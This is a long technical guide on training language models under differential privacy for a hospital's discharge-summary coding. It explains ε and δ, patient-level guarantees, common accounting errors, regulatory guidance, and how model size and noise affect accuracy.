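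Comparing two models by one pair of ε and δ each can even rank them in the wrong order. According to Kulynych, adding enough Gaussian noise to reach ε = 6 with δ = 0.00001 gives less privacy than adding enough to reach ε = 8 with δ = 0.000000001. The hospital should compare values of ε only at the same δ, or ask vendors for μ. The number μ describes DP-SGD well but doesn't fit every private algorithm.

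None of this makes a large ε safe. An audit measures only what one attack extracted, and a better attack may later extract more. Models with the same ε and δ can also leak different amounts, depending on settings such as batch size and learning rate, according to research that Ponomareva and colleagues describe in their 2025 guide. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about another with the same ε.

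### Whose data the guarantee covers

The privacy unit matters as much as ε, but people often forget to state it. Seven of the 12 experts interviewed by Dibia and colleagues said it gets too little attention.

In language-model training, the default unit of protection is usually the text in one row of a batch. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the guarantee therefore depends on the sequence length. If the software cuts notes into pieces of 128 tokens, the stated ε protects only 128 tokens at a time. A developer who shortens the pieces to 32 tokens to save memory reduces the protected unit to 32 tokens, even if ε stays the same.

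Packing, a common way to speed up training, causes a similar problem because it joins several short texts into one sequence, and some versions split a text across two sequences. The 2025 guide recommends turning it off for DP fine-tuning with standard software, since otherwise the privacy calculation needs careful changes.

#### Facts that appear in several records

Group privacy extends a guarantee for one record to several. If a fact appears in k records, removing each one can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all of them can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). The fact therefore has a guarantee of only kε. If ε is 5 per record and a diagnosis appears in 50 records, its formal ε is 250. The factor e^250 has 109 digits, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful for that diagnosis.

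The allowance δ grows even faster. For a group of k records, the general formula multiplies it by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, the group's δ is about 0.22 for three records and above 1 for four. Any algorithm satisfies the definition when δ is 1 or more, so the formula stops guaranteeing any protection long before the group reaches fifty records. A privacy accountant designed for DP-SGD can often prove a better bound for the same group.

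For small groups and a small ε, the loss is more manageable. A person with two accounts in a system that protects each account with ε = 1 has an ε of about 2. The same reasoning applies to a fact that appears in several people's data, such as an inherited illness that five relatives mention to their doctors.

Medical records can easily contain enough notes per patient to weaken a per-note guarantee substantially. The family-medicine notes that Ronaghi and colleagues used averaged 14 per patient. For a patient with 14 notes, ε = 1 per note becomes ε = 14 for all the notes together, which moves the guarantee from the strong tier to the weak one. The ε of a guarantee that covers only a limited time also adds up over longer periods. Facebook used an ε of 2 per person per day for statistics about people's movements, which gives a formal ε of 60 over 30 days.

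#### Protecting whole patients

The natural unit for a hospital is everything one patient contributed, and there are several ways to achieve this:

1. Keep only one note per patient. A guarantee per note is then also a guarantee per patient, but the hospital may have to discard most of its data.
2. Keep at most b notes per patient, and train with a limit of ε/b per note and a suitably smaller δ. For a patient-level ε of 1 and up to 10 notes each, that means 0.1 per note.
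3. Keep at most b notes per patient, but use an accountant designed for groups. Ponomareva and colleagues describe one for DP-SGD that needs less noise than simple group privacy. They suggest using the median number of records per person as a starting value for b.
4. Sample patients instead of notes, and clip each patient's combined gradient. This often gives better accuracy than the third method for the same computing cost, especially when patients' notes differ a lot from one another, or when ε is small and the computing budget large. But it requires changes to how the software loads data, forms batches and clips gradients, and well-known DP libraries didn't offer it when the 2025 guide came out.

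Whichever method the hospital uses, protecting patients rather than notes leaves it with fewer units, and DP works better with more. According to the 2025 guide, fine-tuning a large language model with DP typically takes at least tens of thousands of units. At 14 notes per patient, 50,000 notes would come from about 3,600 patients. There should be fewer discharge summaries per patient, because each hospital stay produces one, but the hospital should still count its patients before promising patient-level protection. The recommended δ also depends on the number of patients, not notes.

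Even a patient-level guarantee depends on accurate records. If one patient has two hospital numbers by mistake, the software treats her as two people. A newborn's notes also contain facts about the mother. The 2025 guide describes methods that link a record to several people and limit how many records each person appears in, but someone still has to identify all those people.

### Errors that make the stated ε too low

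A stated ε is the result of a proof about an algorithm. If the software does something else, the proof doesn't apply.

#### The wrong sampling assumption

Most accounting for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which each step begins by choosing records independently at random. Most training software instead shuffles the data and works through it in batches of a fixed size. Many researchers train this way but still calculate ε as if they had used Poisson sampling. Ponomareva and colleagues trace this error to the experiments in the paper that introduced DP-SGD.

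The actual ε can be up to four times the reported one, according to studies cited in the 2025 guide, especially when training uses little noise and few passes through the data. A reported ε of 2 could therefore be 8, which would raise the maximum certainty of an attacker who starts from even odds from 88% to 99.97%. Using real Poisson sampling or adding enough noise to account for shuffling fixes this. For a finished model, the hospital can ask for an ε that doesn't rely on random sampling, though it will be much larger.

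#### Unreported tuning runs

Tuning runs on the notes add to the privacy loss by an amount that depends on the accounting method. With methods tighter than simple addition, the total loss can grow with the square root of the number of runs, or with the logarithm if the developer chooses that number at random and releases only the best result. The methods that give the lowest totals are invalid if the developer uses earlier results to decide which settings to try next, as many automatic tuning tools do.

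Ponomareva and colleagues recommend tuning hyperparameters on similar public data where possible, because this doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Otherwise, they want developers to report one ε for the final run and ideally a second that includes the tuning. They consider DP training of the final model more important than exact accounting for the tuning. That seems reasonable if the developer reports both values or admits that one is missing, but a buyer can't judge a guarantee that leaves out the tuning without saying so.

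#### Parts of the model that mix records

Clipping limits a record's influence only if the record's gradient doesn't depend on other records in the batch. Batch normalisation violates this condition because it rescales values using the average of the whole batch. Some features of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, also violate it. If each part can process only a limited number of tokens per batch, one patient's note can change how the model processes another's. For DP fine-tuning, the 2025 guide also advises against load-balancing losses, which are meant to spread tokens evenly across the parts.

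Adding too little noise is another possible error. To save time, some software updates only parameters with a non-zero gradient. If it also skips the noise for the other parameters, the pattern of changes shows which words were in the batch, and the privacy guarantee no longer holds.

#### The division after the noise

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) reported a less obvious gap between the privacy proofs and the software. Standard proofs cover the noisy sum of the clipped gradients. The software then divides this sum to get an average, which is harmless post-processing if the divisor is fixed in advance. But some software divides by the actual number of records in the batch, and some by the expected batch size, which depends on the total number of records in the dataset. Adding one patient's note can then change the divisor, and therefore the spread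 of the noise.

The change is tiny, but each trained parameter gives the attacker another sample of the noise, so the leak grows with the number of trained parameters. In one case that Wang and colleagues calculated, an attacker who misses half of the members would mistake fewer than 20% of non-members for members, compared with more than 40% under the standard analysis.

An audit of the software for four published methods on small image datasets found that each leaked more in a single training step than the standard guarantee allows. Three of the four used Opacus, Meta's library for DP training. A review of its code found that versions 0.13 to 1.5 use a divisor that depends on the data. Opacus is also the only library the 2025 guide names as having proper Poisson sampling, so software that implements one part of the guarantee correctly can still have errors in another.

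It is unclear how much this matters for the hospital. Wang and colleagues used small datasets because an exact audit of a large one takes too much computing power. Their attacker also sees the updates during training, not just the finished model. With 50,000 notes and division by Nq, one more record changes the spread of the noise by one part in 50,000. By a rough calculation, an attacker needs over a billion samples of noise to measure that difference. Full fine-tuning of a model with a few billion parameters provides that many in one step, but a LoRA run with half a million trained parameters needs over 2,000 steps. The attacker would also learn only whether the dataset had one more record, and under the zero-out definition N never changes. The hospital can avoid the problem by dividing by a fixed number.

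Ordinary programming mistakes are another risk. A post listed on *Ted is writing things*, a blog about privacy research, reports that a new auditing method found bugs in DP libraries. An audit of the finished model can reveal serious errors of this kind but can't prove that none remain.

#### What a complete guarantee says

To make such errors easier to find, Ponomareva and colleagues recommend publishing much more than ε. For the hospital's model, a complete statement might read:

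> The released weights satisfy differential privacy with ε = 2 and δ = 0.000001. The guarantee protects all of a patient's notes, with at most five notes per patient, and neighboring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one patient. It covers the final training run and 20 tuning runs. Training used Poisson sampling, as the privacy accounting requires. The hospital's staff and computers had access to the original notes.

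If a vendor gives only "ε = 2", the hospital can't tell whether the number refers to a patient or to 128 tokens, or whether it includes tuning.

### What laws and official guidance ask for

The main EU guidance on privacy in AI models comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep national regulators consistent. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, doesn't apply to the use of an anonymous model if that use involves no personal data. If the model isn't anonymous, a hospital that shares it may be sharing patient data, and the recipient should check that the developer used the data lawfully.

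According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and they decide case by case from the developer's documentation.

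The opinion does not set an ε. It lists optional measures, including limiting the personal data collected, making people harder to identify, and testing the model against current attacks. PSCE's *Processing personal data in AI models*, a summary of the opinion, mentions DP as one technique for regulators to consider.

A DP guarantee only partly fits this legal test. DP assumes an attacker who knows almost everything, while the legal test covers methods that people are reasonably likely to use. A model with a fairly large ε might therefore pass if it resists realistic attacks. But a small ε per note might not be enough if the same diagnosis appears in 20 of a patient's notes. A hospital that wants to call its model anonymous should document the patient-level guarantee and the results of attack tests. In their short review of legal research, Dibia and colleagues similarly conclude that DP can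 help an organisation meet privacy requirements, but that the details of the guarantee and its context matter.

In the United States, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives NIST's advice on assessing vendors' claims. It isn't a legal standard and doesn't oblige the hospital to use any particular ε. It arranges the things to check in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes common mistakes in implementing the mathematics. It also gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone. No useful DP guarantee supports that promise, since any ε above 0 allows an attacker to learn something.

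US health-privacy rules don't set one either. HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records. They can remove 18 types of identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, or have an expert determine that the risk of identifying a patient is very small. An expert could use a DP guarantee as evidence, but would still have to decide what counts as "very small".

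In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines criticises the US Commerce Department's June 2026 order against adding noise to official statistics. The order covers products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, not models that hospitals train.

### Choosing a limit for the hospital

Since none of these texts provides a number, the hospital has to choose one. It could start with the secret it most wants to protect. Suppose an attacker initially considers two versions of a patient's notes equally likely, and the hospital wants to keep the attacker from becoming more than 90% certain which is real. The trained model can change the odds between the two versions by a factor of at most e^(2ε). Certainty of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so 2ε can be at most 2.2, which limits ε to 1.1 per patient. For an HIV clinic, where being in the data is enough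 to reveal a patient's diagnosis, 90% may be far too high. Limiting the attacker to 60% certainty about whether a patient is in the data would require an ε of about 0.4.

The hospital should also decide in advance what to do if no model reaches its accuracy threshold within that limit. For example, it might allow a patient-level ε of up to 4, but only if the model also passes attack tests and stays inside the hospital. If the threshold required a higher ε, the hospital could use a public model or leave the coding to its clerks.

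## Testing a small model under a strong guarantee

The hospital's first option is a small model with an ε of at most 1. Whether such a model can reach the accuracy threshold depends largely on how many patients the hospital has, how many parameters it will train and how many training steps it needs. The hospital can work out these numbers in advance, so it can reject some plans with simple arithmetic.

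### The noise in one training step

After DP-SGD divides by the batch size B, the noise on each trained parameter has a standard deviation of σC/B, where σ is the noise multiplier and C the clipping limit. With d trained parameters, the whole noise vector has a length, or norm, of about

σC√d / B.

The useful part of the update is the average of the clipped gradients. Its length is at most C, and usually much less, because the gradients from different notes point in different directions.

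Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, give a bound on how much one noisy step can be expected to lower the loss. In its simplest case, where clipping leaves the gradients unchanged and the learning rate is the best possible one, the guaranteed progress is a fraction G²/(G² + N²) of what it would be without noise. G is the length of the average gradient and N the length of the noise. The table uses σ = 1, C = 1, a batch of 5,000 and a gradient of length 0.5:

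| What the hospital trains | Parameters trained | Length of the noise | Progress left |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on a one-billion-parameter model | 0.53 million | 0.15 | 92% |
| All of a very small model | 25 million | 1.0 | 20% |
| All of RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 2.2 | 5% |
| All of a one-billion-parameter model | 1 billion | 6.3 | 0.6% |

The last column is too pessimistic for pretrained models. The bound assumes that the loss could curve equally sharply in every direction, but in practice much of the noise falls in directions that hardly affect the predictions. This is why people can fine-tune billion-parameter models under DP at all. The table is better for comparing plans than for predicting a score.

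### How much noise a strong guarantee needs

The table doesn't give ε, which also depends on the size of the dataset and the length of training. In their 2023 guide, Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with a million records, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. One pass through the data takes 200 steps and gives ε = 0.59. A hundred passes raise ε only about eightfold, to 4.62. An older accounting method gives 1.2 and 4.95 for the same two runs, so the shorter run's guarantee counts as strong only under the newer method.

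The hospital has far fewer records, say one discharge summary from each of 50,000 patients. A batch of 5,000 is then 10% of the data instead of 0.5%, so each step is 20 times as likely to use any given note. To reach ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶ after 1,000 steps, the hospital must raise σ from 1 to about 13. Even with LoRA, the noise then has a length of about 1.9, nearly twice the longest possible signal.

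The calculation behind those figures is short. When σ is large, the privacy of the whole run is close to that of a single release of Gaussian noise with μ = q√T/σ, where q is the share of the data in each batch, T the number of steps and μ the summary number that Kulynych recommends reporting. An ε of 1 at this δ corresponds to a μ of about 0.24. Solving for σ, and using q = B/n for a dataset of n patients, gives

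length of the noise ≈ C√(dT) / (μn).

Once batches are large, the noise no longer depends on their size, so the hospital can reduce it only by training fewer parameters, taking fewer steps, finding more patients or accepting a weaker guarantee. Ten times as many patients would bring the noise down to about 0.2. If the 50,000 notes came from only 10,000 patients, and the hospital applied the guarantee to each patient rather than each note, the noise would rise to almost 10.

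The model can still learn when the noise is longer than the signal, because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly cancels out over many steps, while the signal adds up. But learning becomes slow, and the hospital can't just train for longer, because extra steps at the same ε require more noise at each step.

### Forecasting accuracy before the private run

To turn a noise level into an accuracy, the hospital needs an experiment. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a cheap one. It relies on the assumption that, for a fixed clipping limit and number of steps, accuracy depends on σC/B and not on σ and B separately. A batch of 100 with σ = 0.02 has the same σC/B as a batch of 5,000 with σ = 1, and each step takes a fiftieth of the computation. The procedure is:

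1. Find a small batch size and a learning rate that work well without DP.
2. Train with clipping but no noise, at several values of C. Keep the smallest C that lowers accuracy only slightly.
3. Add different amounts of noise and plot accuracy against σC/B.
4. Read off the largest σC/B at which the model still passes the accuracy threshold.
5. With accounting software, look for a σ and a B that have this noise level and also meet the limit on ε.

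In the curve from step 3, accuracy usually hardly changes up to a certain noise level and then falls. If no batch size within its budget keeps the noise below that level, the hospital can drop the plan before paying for the full run.

Two earlier studies confirmed the assumption for models that predict the next word. It could fail for other models, because training with very large batches sometimes produces models that do worse on new data, and the best learning rate may change with the batch size. The small trial runs also have almost no privacy protection, so the hospital should do them on similar public data where it can.

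### What theory rules out

A better algorithm than DP-SGD might seem to be a way out. For one broad class of problems, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that there is a limit to how much any algorithm can help. The class consists of convex problems, whose loss has no false minima for training to get stuck in, and in which each record has a limited influence on the loss. After rescaling the problem to a standard size and ignoring constant factors, they showed that on the hardest datasets every (ε, δ)-DP algorithm must end up with an average training loss above the best possible one by at least

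√d / (εn),

up to a maximum of 1. (They state the result for the total loss, which is n times larger.) A version of noisy gradient descent comes within logarithmic factors of this limit, so there is little left to gain.

For 0.53 million parameters, 50,000 patients and ε = 1, the expression is about 0.015. For a billion parameters it is 0.63. Doubling either the number of patients or ε halves it, and four times as many parameters require twice as many patients to keep it unchanged. The noise formula above has the same √d and n, so the hospital would face much the same trade-off with a better optimiser.

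Ordinary training also has error because the data are only a sample, and for convex problems this sampling error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The error added by privacy is larger when n is less than d/ε². Under these formulas, with LoRA and ε = 1, the hospital would need about 530,000 patients before privacy stopped being the main source of error.

Neural networks aren't convex, so none of this is proven for the hospital's model. Ponomareva and colleagues also cite work showing that the dependence on d can weaken or disappear for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. The bound describes the worst case, and fine-tuning a pretrained model on a familiar task can be much easier.

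#### A recent claim about DP-SGD

Ertan and van Dijk (2026) conclude in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that, under the usual worst-case assumptions, DP-SGD "cannot simultaneously achieve strong privacy and high utility". Their theorem is narrower than this conclusion, which seems to rule out this option.

It covers a single pass through shuffled data in M steps. The attacker sees every noisy update and knows the sum of everyone else's clipped gradients, so subtracting that sum leaves one number per step to examine. If the patient wasn't in the data, all M numbers are pure noise. If she was, one of them is higher by 1/σ, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The attacker looks at the largest number and accuses the patient if it is suspiciously high. The largest of M pure-noise values tends to be around √(2 ln M), so a shift greater than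 that often stands out. The theorem therefore says that at least one of these must hold:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or κ ≥ (1/√8) × (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

κ measures how far the attacker can get from guessing, on a scale from 0 to about 0.71. With M = 390, the first condition requires σ to be at least 0.29. Below that, the attacker's rates of false accusations and missed members can add up to 56% or less, compared with 100% for guessing. For Poisson sampling the threshold for σ is the same, and the bound on κ is about 37% lower.

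These noise thresholds are very low. At M = 390 and σ = 0.29, a privacy accountant gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass, so nobody aiming for ε = 1 would use so little noise. The theorem affects neither the million-record run nor the hospital's plan. The million-record run had σ = 1 and reached ε = 0.59. The hospital's plan has ten steps per pass, which makes the threshold 0.47, and its σ is about 13.

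It also doesn't address accuracy, which Ertan and van Dijk tested in experiments with the noise set at the threshold. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the accuracy of an image classifier trained for 25 passes with batches of 128 fell from 82.2% to 43.4%. With batches of 512 and a slightly larger σ, it fell only from 79.5% to 61.9%, as expected if accuracy depends on the noise left after the division. A text classifier with 136 million parameters dropped from 91.4% to 82.6% on news topics with batches of 128. Since the guarantees in these runs were far too weak to be useful, the losses are a fair warning about small batches. They don't prove that strong privacy and good accuracy are incompatible, and Ertan and van Dijk say that private learning remains feasible in practice.

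### Why small models lose more

The noise formula favours small models, because fewer parameters mean less noise. Experiments with pretrained models show the opposite. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned three related models at ε = 5 on MNLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would score about 33%:

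| Model | Parameters | All parameters trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 82 million | 57.5 | 53.7 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 125 million | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 77.7 | 79.8 |

With all parameters trained, the largest model's noise vector is about twice as long as the smallest model's, yet the largest model scores 20 points higher. Bigger models also do better on this test without DP, so the noise isn't responsible for the whole gap.

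The rest is probably due to how much each model has left to learn. A good pretrained model already represents most of what the task needs, such as negation or whether two phrases mean the same thing. Fine-tuning mainly has to connect those features to the right answers, and a few strong, consistent gradients can do that despite the noise. A weaker model has to build some of the features during fine-tuning, which takes many small, coordinated changes that noise easily drowns out. The LoRA column fits this explanation. Restricting the changes helped the largest model and hurt the smallest, perhaps because the smallest needed to change more than LoRA allowed.

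A model with no pretraining is the extreme case. Ponomareva and colleagues report that, as of 2023, the best private model trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8. The same model reached 76.8% without DP. If the hospital used a small model that had never seen a discharge summary, the model would have to learn the abbreviations, layout and codes despite the noise added during private training.

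### Where small private models have worked

#### Pretraining on the right text

One way to leave less for private training to do is to choose the public text more carefully. Yu, Gopi and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Pre-training for Private Fine-tuning*, tried this with emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose staff emails are available for research. The method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier under DP to tell the private emails from ordinary web text. This step alone had an ε of 0.7.
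2. Rank a large public collection of web pages with the classifier, keep the pages most like the emails, and pretrain a small model on those. By post-processing, this has no privacy cost.
3. Fine-tune the model on the emails with DP.

The total ε was 7.3, with δ = 10⁻⁷. A model with 82 million parameters, pretrained on the selected text, predicted emails as well as a model with 124 million parameters and ordinary pretraining. Selection improved results at every ε tested, from 2.3 to 10.9, and helped less when fine-tuning had no DP. Selection suits small models because they can learn only a limited amount. A model with 21 million parameters did no better after pretraining on the whole collection than on a random 15% of it, so for such a model the choice of text matters more than the amount.

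The fine-tuned small models also beat GPT2-XL, a public model with 1.5 billion parameters that had not trained on the emails. GPT2-XL was a weak baseline even in 2023, and the hospital shouldn't expect to beat today's public models so easily.

The result isn't evidence for a strong guarantee either. An ε of 7.3 is moderate, and the privacy unit was a sequence of 256 tokens, not everything an employee wrote. Training used 80% of about 70,000 sequences, which is close to the hospital's 50,000 notes, so the study is a useful guide to what a dataset of this size can support. Yu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, say the method also helped train a text-prediction model now used in many applications.

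#### Training on very many people

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the best-known case of small models with person-level guarantees. Its models suggest the next word and have to run on a phone. They are trained by federated learning, in which each phone computes an update from its owner's typing and sends only that update to be combined with others. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reported that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had DP guarantees and that future launches would require them. By February 2024, more than 30 such models covered at least seven languages and 15 countries. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), their user-level ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

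The lowest figure shows that a small model with a strong guarantee can be good enough for a real product, though the highest shows that even Google didn't manage, or didn't choose, a strong guarantee everywhere. The hospital can't match the number of people. At the same ε and δ, with the same number of parameters and steps and large enough batches, the noise with five million phones would be a hundredth of the noise with 50,000 patients. Suggesting a word is also a forgiving task, since a bad suggestion does the user almost no harm.

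One part of Google's approach could still be useful to a hospital. Phones aren't always available for training, so Google can't sample them at random, as the usual accounting for DP-SGD requires. Ponomareva and colleagues describe an alternative, DP-FTRL, which has been used to train production models of this kind. It adds noise to the running total of the gradients instead of to each gradient, so the noise in later steps partly cancels the noise in earlier ones. The guarantee holds without random sampling, provided that each person's data are used a limited number of times and, if training makes several passes, with enough steps between uses. A hospital whose software can only shuffle its data could therefore use DP-FTRL and report a valid ε.

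### Training only some of the layers

*DP-SelFT*, from May 2026, is an attempt to get more out of pretrained models when data are scarce. Sha and colleagues reasoned that some layers of a model are worth training under DP and others are not, because noise does more damage there than the learning is worth. Finding out which is which would normally use up privacy budget, so they do the search on artificial data:

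1. A commercial language model writes generic examples from a description of the task alone, such as "write a movie review". It never sees a private record.
2. Each private record votes for the example most similar to it. The method adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the most popular examples and labels them by a noisy majority vote. This has an ε of 0.3.
3. For each candidate set of layers, a temporary model trains on these examples while the algorithm disturbs its updates in the most harmful way possible, at the strength of the real DP noise. The set that gives the best accuracy afterwards wins.
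4. The real training run updates only those layers, using the rest of the privacy budget.

The table shows average accuracy over four classification tasks. RoBERTa-Large and OPT-350M are similar in size.

| Model and method | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, all parameters | 73.0 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large, LoRA | 71.3 | 74.9 | 76.0 |
| RoBERTa-Large, DP-SelFT | 74.5 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
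| OPT-350M, all parameters | 59.9 | 65.0 | 67.3 |
| OPT-350M, LoRA | 56.2 | 58.4 | 60.0 |
| OPT-350M, DP-SelFT | 60.3 | 67.3 | 69.2 |

All of these models trained on only 1,024 records, in batches of 64. This is a severe test, since the hospital has about 50 times as many notes. According to the noise formula, training all of RoBERTa-Large in this setting at ε = 1 adds noise more than 2,000 times as long as the longest possible signal, yet the model correctly labelled 93% of film reviews as positive or negative. It had presumably learned most of what it needed before private training began. When the reviews had to be sorted into five grades instead of two, it got only 46.3% right. Assigning diagnostic codes is probably more like the five-grade task.

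The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of layers. At ε = 1, RoBERTa-Large beat OPT-350M by 13 points or more with every method in the table, while DP-SelFT improved on the best alternative by 1.0 and 0.4 points. Some of the benefit may also be available without selecting layers. When Sha and colleagues trained the LoRA model on artificial examples from GPT-4o before private training, its MNLI score at ε = 5 rose from 79.8% to 81.9%. LoRA combined with DP-SelFT scored 80.5% without this extra training and 82.4% with it.

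The results also show that training fewer parameters is not always better. LoRA did worse than training all parameters for both models at ε = 1, and for OPT-350M at every ε. Training too few layers was worse still. On MNLI at ε = 5, RoBERTa-Large's accuracy collapsed with fewer than nine trained layers, peaked at 15 and then slowly declined.

### Signs of failure and what to try

A poor score from a private model can have several causes, and only some of them have to do with noise. Comparing a few runs, preferably on similar public data, helps to separate them:

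- If the model misses the threshold even without DP, it is too weak or the notes are too few. Changing the privacy settings won't help.
- If accuracy falls as soon as clipping is on, before any noise, then C is too small or the learning rate too low. When nearly all gradients exceed the limit, halving C and doubling the learning rate leaves the update unchanged, so the hospital should tune the two together.
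- If accuracy falls only when the noise comes in, the noise is the problem.
- If the private model scores no higher than the public baseline, or gives almost every note one of the commonest codes, it has learned little from the notes.

More data is the best remedy when noise is the problem. The hospital could include older summaries or train jointly with other hospitals. Duplicating existing notes doesn't help, because each copy reveals more about the same patient.

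The next step is to try larger batches. At first, doubling the batch almost halves the noise in the average for the same ε. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that larger batches stop helping much at a size of roughly n√(ε/T). For n = 50,000 patients, ε = 1 and T = 1,000 steps, that is about 1,600, so the batch of 5,000 in the example above mostly wastes computing time. With a million patients, it would be about 32,000. If a batch doesn't fit into memory, the software can process it in parts, sum the clipped gradients and add the noise once at the end. The number of steps also needs tuning, and the hospital must fix a maximum before the run starts because σ depends on it.

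The third remedy is to train fewer parameters. Training a quarter of the parameters halves the noise, but the model may then be unable to learn the task, as happened with OPT-350M. The hospital should compare LoRA, training selected layers and full fine-tuning instead of assuming that training the fewest parameters works best.

Better-matched pretraining takes the most work if it means pretraining a new model. But the hospital knows its notes are medical, so it can first replace its general model with a public one trained on medical text, which uses no privacy budget. Private selection, as in Yu and colleagues, makes sense only if the medical model isn't a close enough match. If the small model still misses the threshold at ε = 1, the hospital can keep the guarantee and start from a larger pretrained model, or keep the small model and accept a weaker guarantee.

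## Fine-tuning a large pretrained model under differential privacy

In DP-SGD, the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, and around 2020 many researchers believed that small, simple models suited DP best. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021), by Da Yu and colleagues, cites Tramèr and Boneh among those who had found smaller private models to be more accurate. Pretrained language models turned out to have the better features that Tramèr and Boneh had called for in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*.

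### The experiments that changed the picture

Yu, Naik and colleagues used LoRA with DP to fine-tune two sizes of RoBERTa on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. They also fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on DART, where the model turns table entries into sentences. The MNLI scores are percentages of correct answers at ε = 6.7. The DART scores, at ε = 6.8, use BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences on a scale from 0 to 100.

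| Task | Model | Parameters | With DP | Without DP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | RoBERTa-Base | 125 million | 83.5 | 87.6 | 4.1 |
| MNLI | RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 87.8 | 90.2 | 2.4 |
| DART | GPT-2-Small | 117 million | 38.5 | | |
| DART | GPT-2-Medium | 345 million | 42.0 | 47.1 | 5.1 |
| DART | GPT-2-Large | 774 million | 43.1 | 47.5 | 4.4 |
| DART | GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 48.1 | 4.3 |

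The larger models scored higher, and their scores dropped less under DP. In MNLI runs repeated with larger batches and more precise arithmetic, RoBERTa-Large reached 89.0%, only 1.2 points below its score without DP. Size helped less on E2E, an easier task of describing restaurants, where BLEU peaked at 66.7 with GPT-2-Large and fell to 66.1 with GPT-2-XL.

In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion with full fine-tuning. They tuned the training settings on the smallest model of each family and reused them for the rest, so the tuning couldn't favour the larger models. The larger models still did better on MNLI, E2E and five other tasks.

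All of these models are small by today's standards. Yu, Naik and colleagues suggested that the large models of 2021 might not have reached the size at which the noise outweighs the benefit.

### Does size still help at ε = 1?

For models with a few hundred million parameters and plenty of data, choosing a larger model seems to allow both a much stronger privacy guarantee and better accuracy. In Yu, Naik and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa-Large scored 86.8% on MNLI at ε = 1, higher than RoBERTa-Base scored at ε = 6.7, where the privacy guarantee is weaker. The same was true on two of the three other tasks.

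However, the ε in that test is for a generous δ of 1/n. At a δ a thousand times smaller, the same runs have an ε of 1.6 to 1.8. The datasets were also larger than the hospital's, with 67,000 to 392,000 records. The task for the smallest was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, which is much easier than coding a discharge summary.

For models with billions of parameters, the evidence is thin. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *SynBench*, compared Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model with DP, had it write artificial records, trained a classifier on those records and tested it on real ones. The scores are micro-F1, a measure that counts both missed and wrongly assigned labels, at ε = 1:

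| Dataset | Records | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSYTAR (posts about drug side effects) | 5,102 | 34.4 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| N2C2'08 (discharge summaries) | 620 | 70.9 | 68.4 | 68.9 |
| DMSAFN (financial news) | 3,876 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| ASYLAX (asylum cases) | 7,999 | 40.3 | 37.2 | 27.6 |

The largest model won only on PSYTAR, and at ε = 0.5 the result was the same. Without DP, scores generally rose with size.

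This is weak evidence against large models, because most of these models had learned hardly anything. Always guessing the most common label would score 41.8 on PSYTAR, more than any of the three models, and about 41 on DMSAFN. Some results also make little sense as measures of learning. The three-billion model scored 62.6 on DMSAFN at ε = 0.5, far above its score at ε = 1, and the one-billion model did better on N2C2'08 with DP than without it.

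Such failures are unsurprising with so few records. At the same ε, the noise formula for small models gives ten times as much noise for 5,000 records as for the hospital's 50,000. The study is a good reason not to expect a larger model to make up for a small dataset. It doesn't show which size the hospital should choose when it has enough data for private training to work.

### Why extra parameters can be harmless

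Much of the noise in DP-SGD falls in directions that hardly affect the predictions, and a short calculation shows how much this helps. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise on each parameter, η the learning rate, and H the matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. On average, the noise in one small step raises the loss by

½ η² s² tr(H),

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. Dividing the trace by the largest curvature, λ, gives an effective dimension r = tr(H)/λ. If the loss curves equally in every direction, r equals the number of parameters d. If it curves in only a few, r is much smaller.

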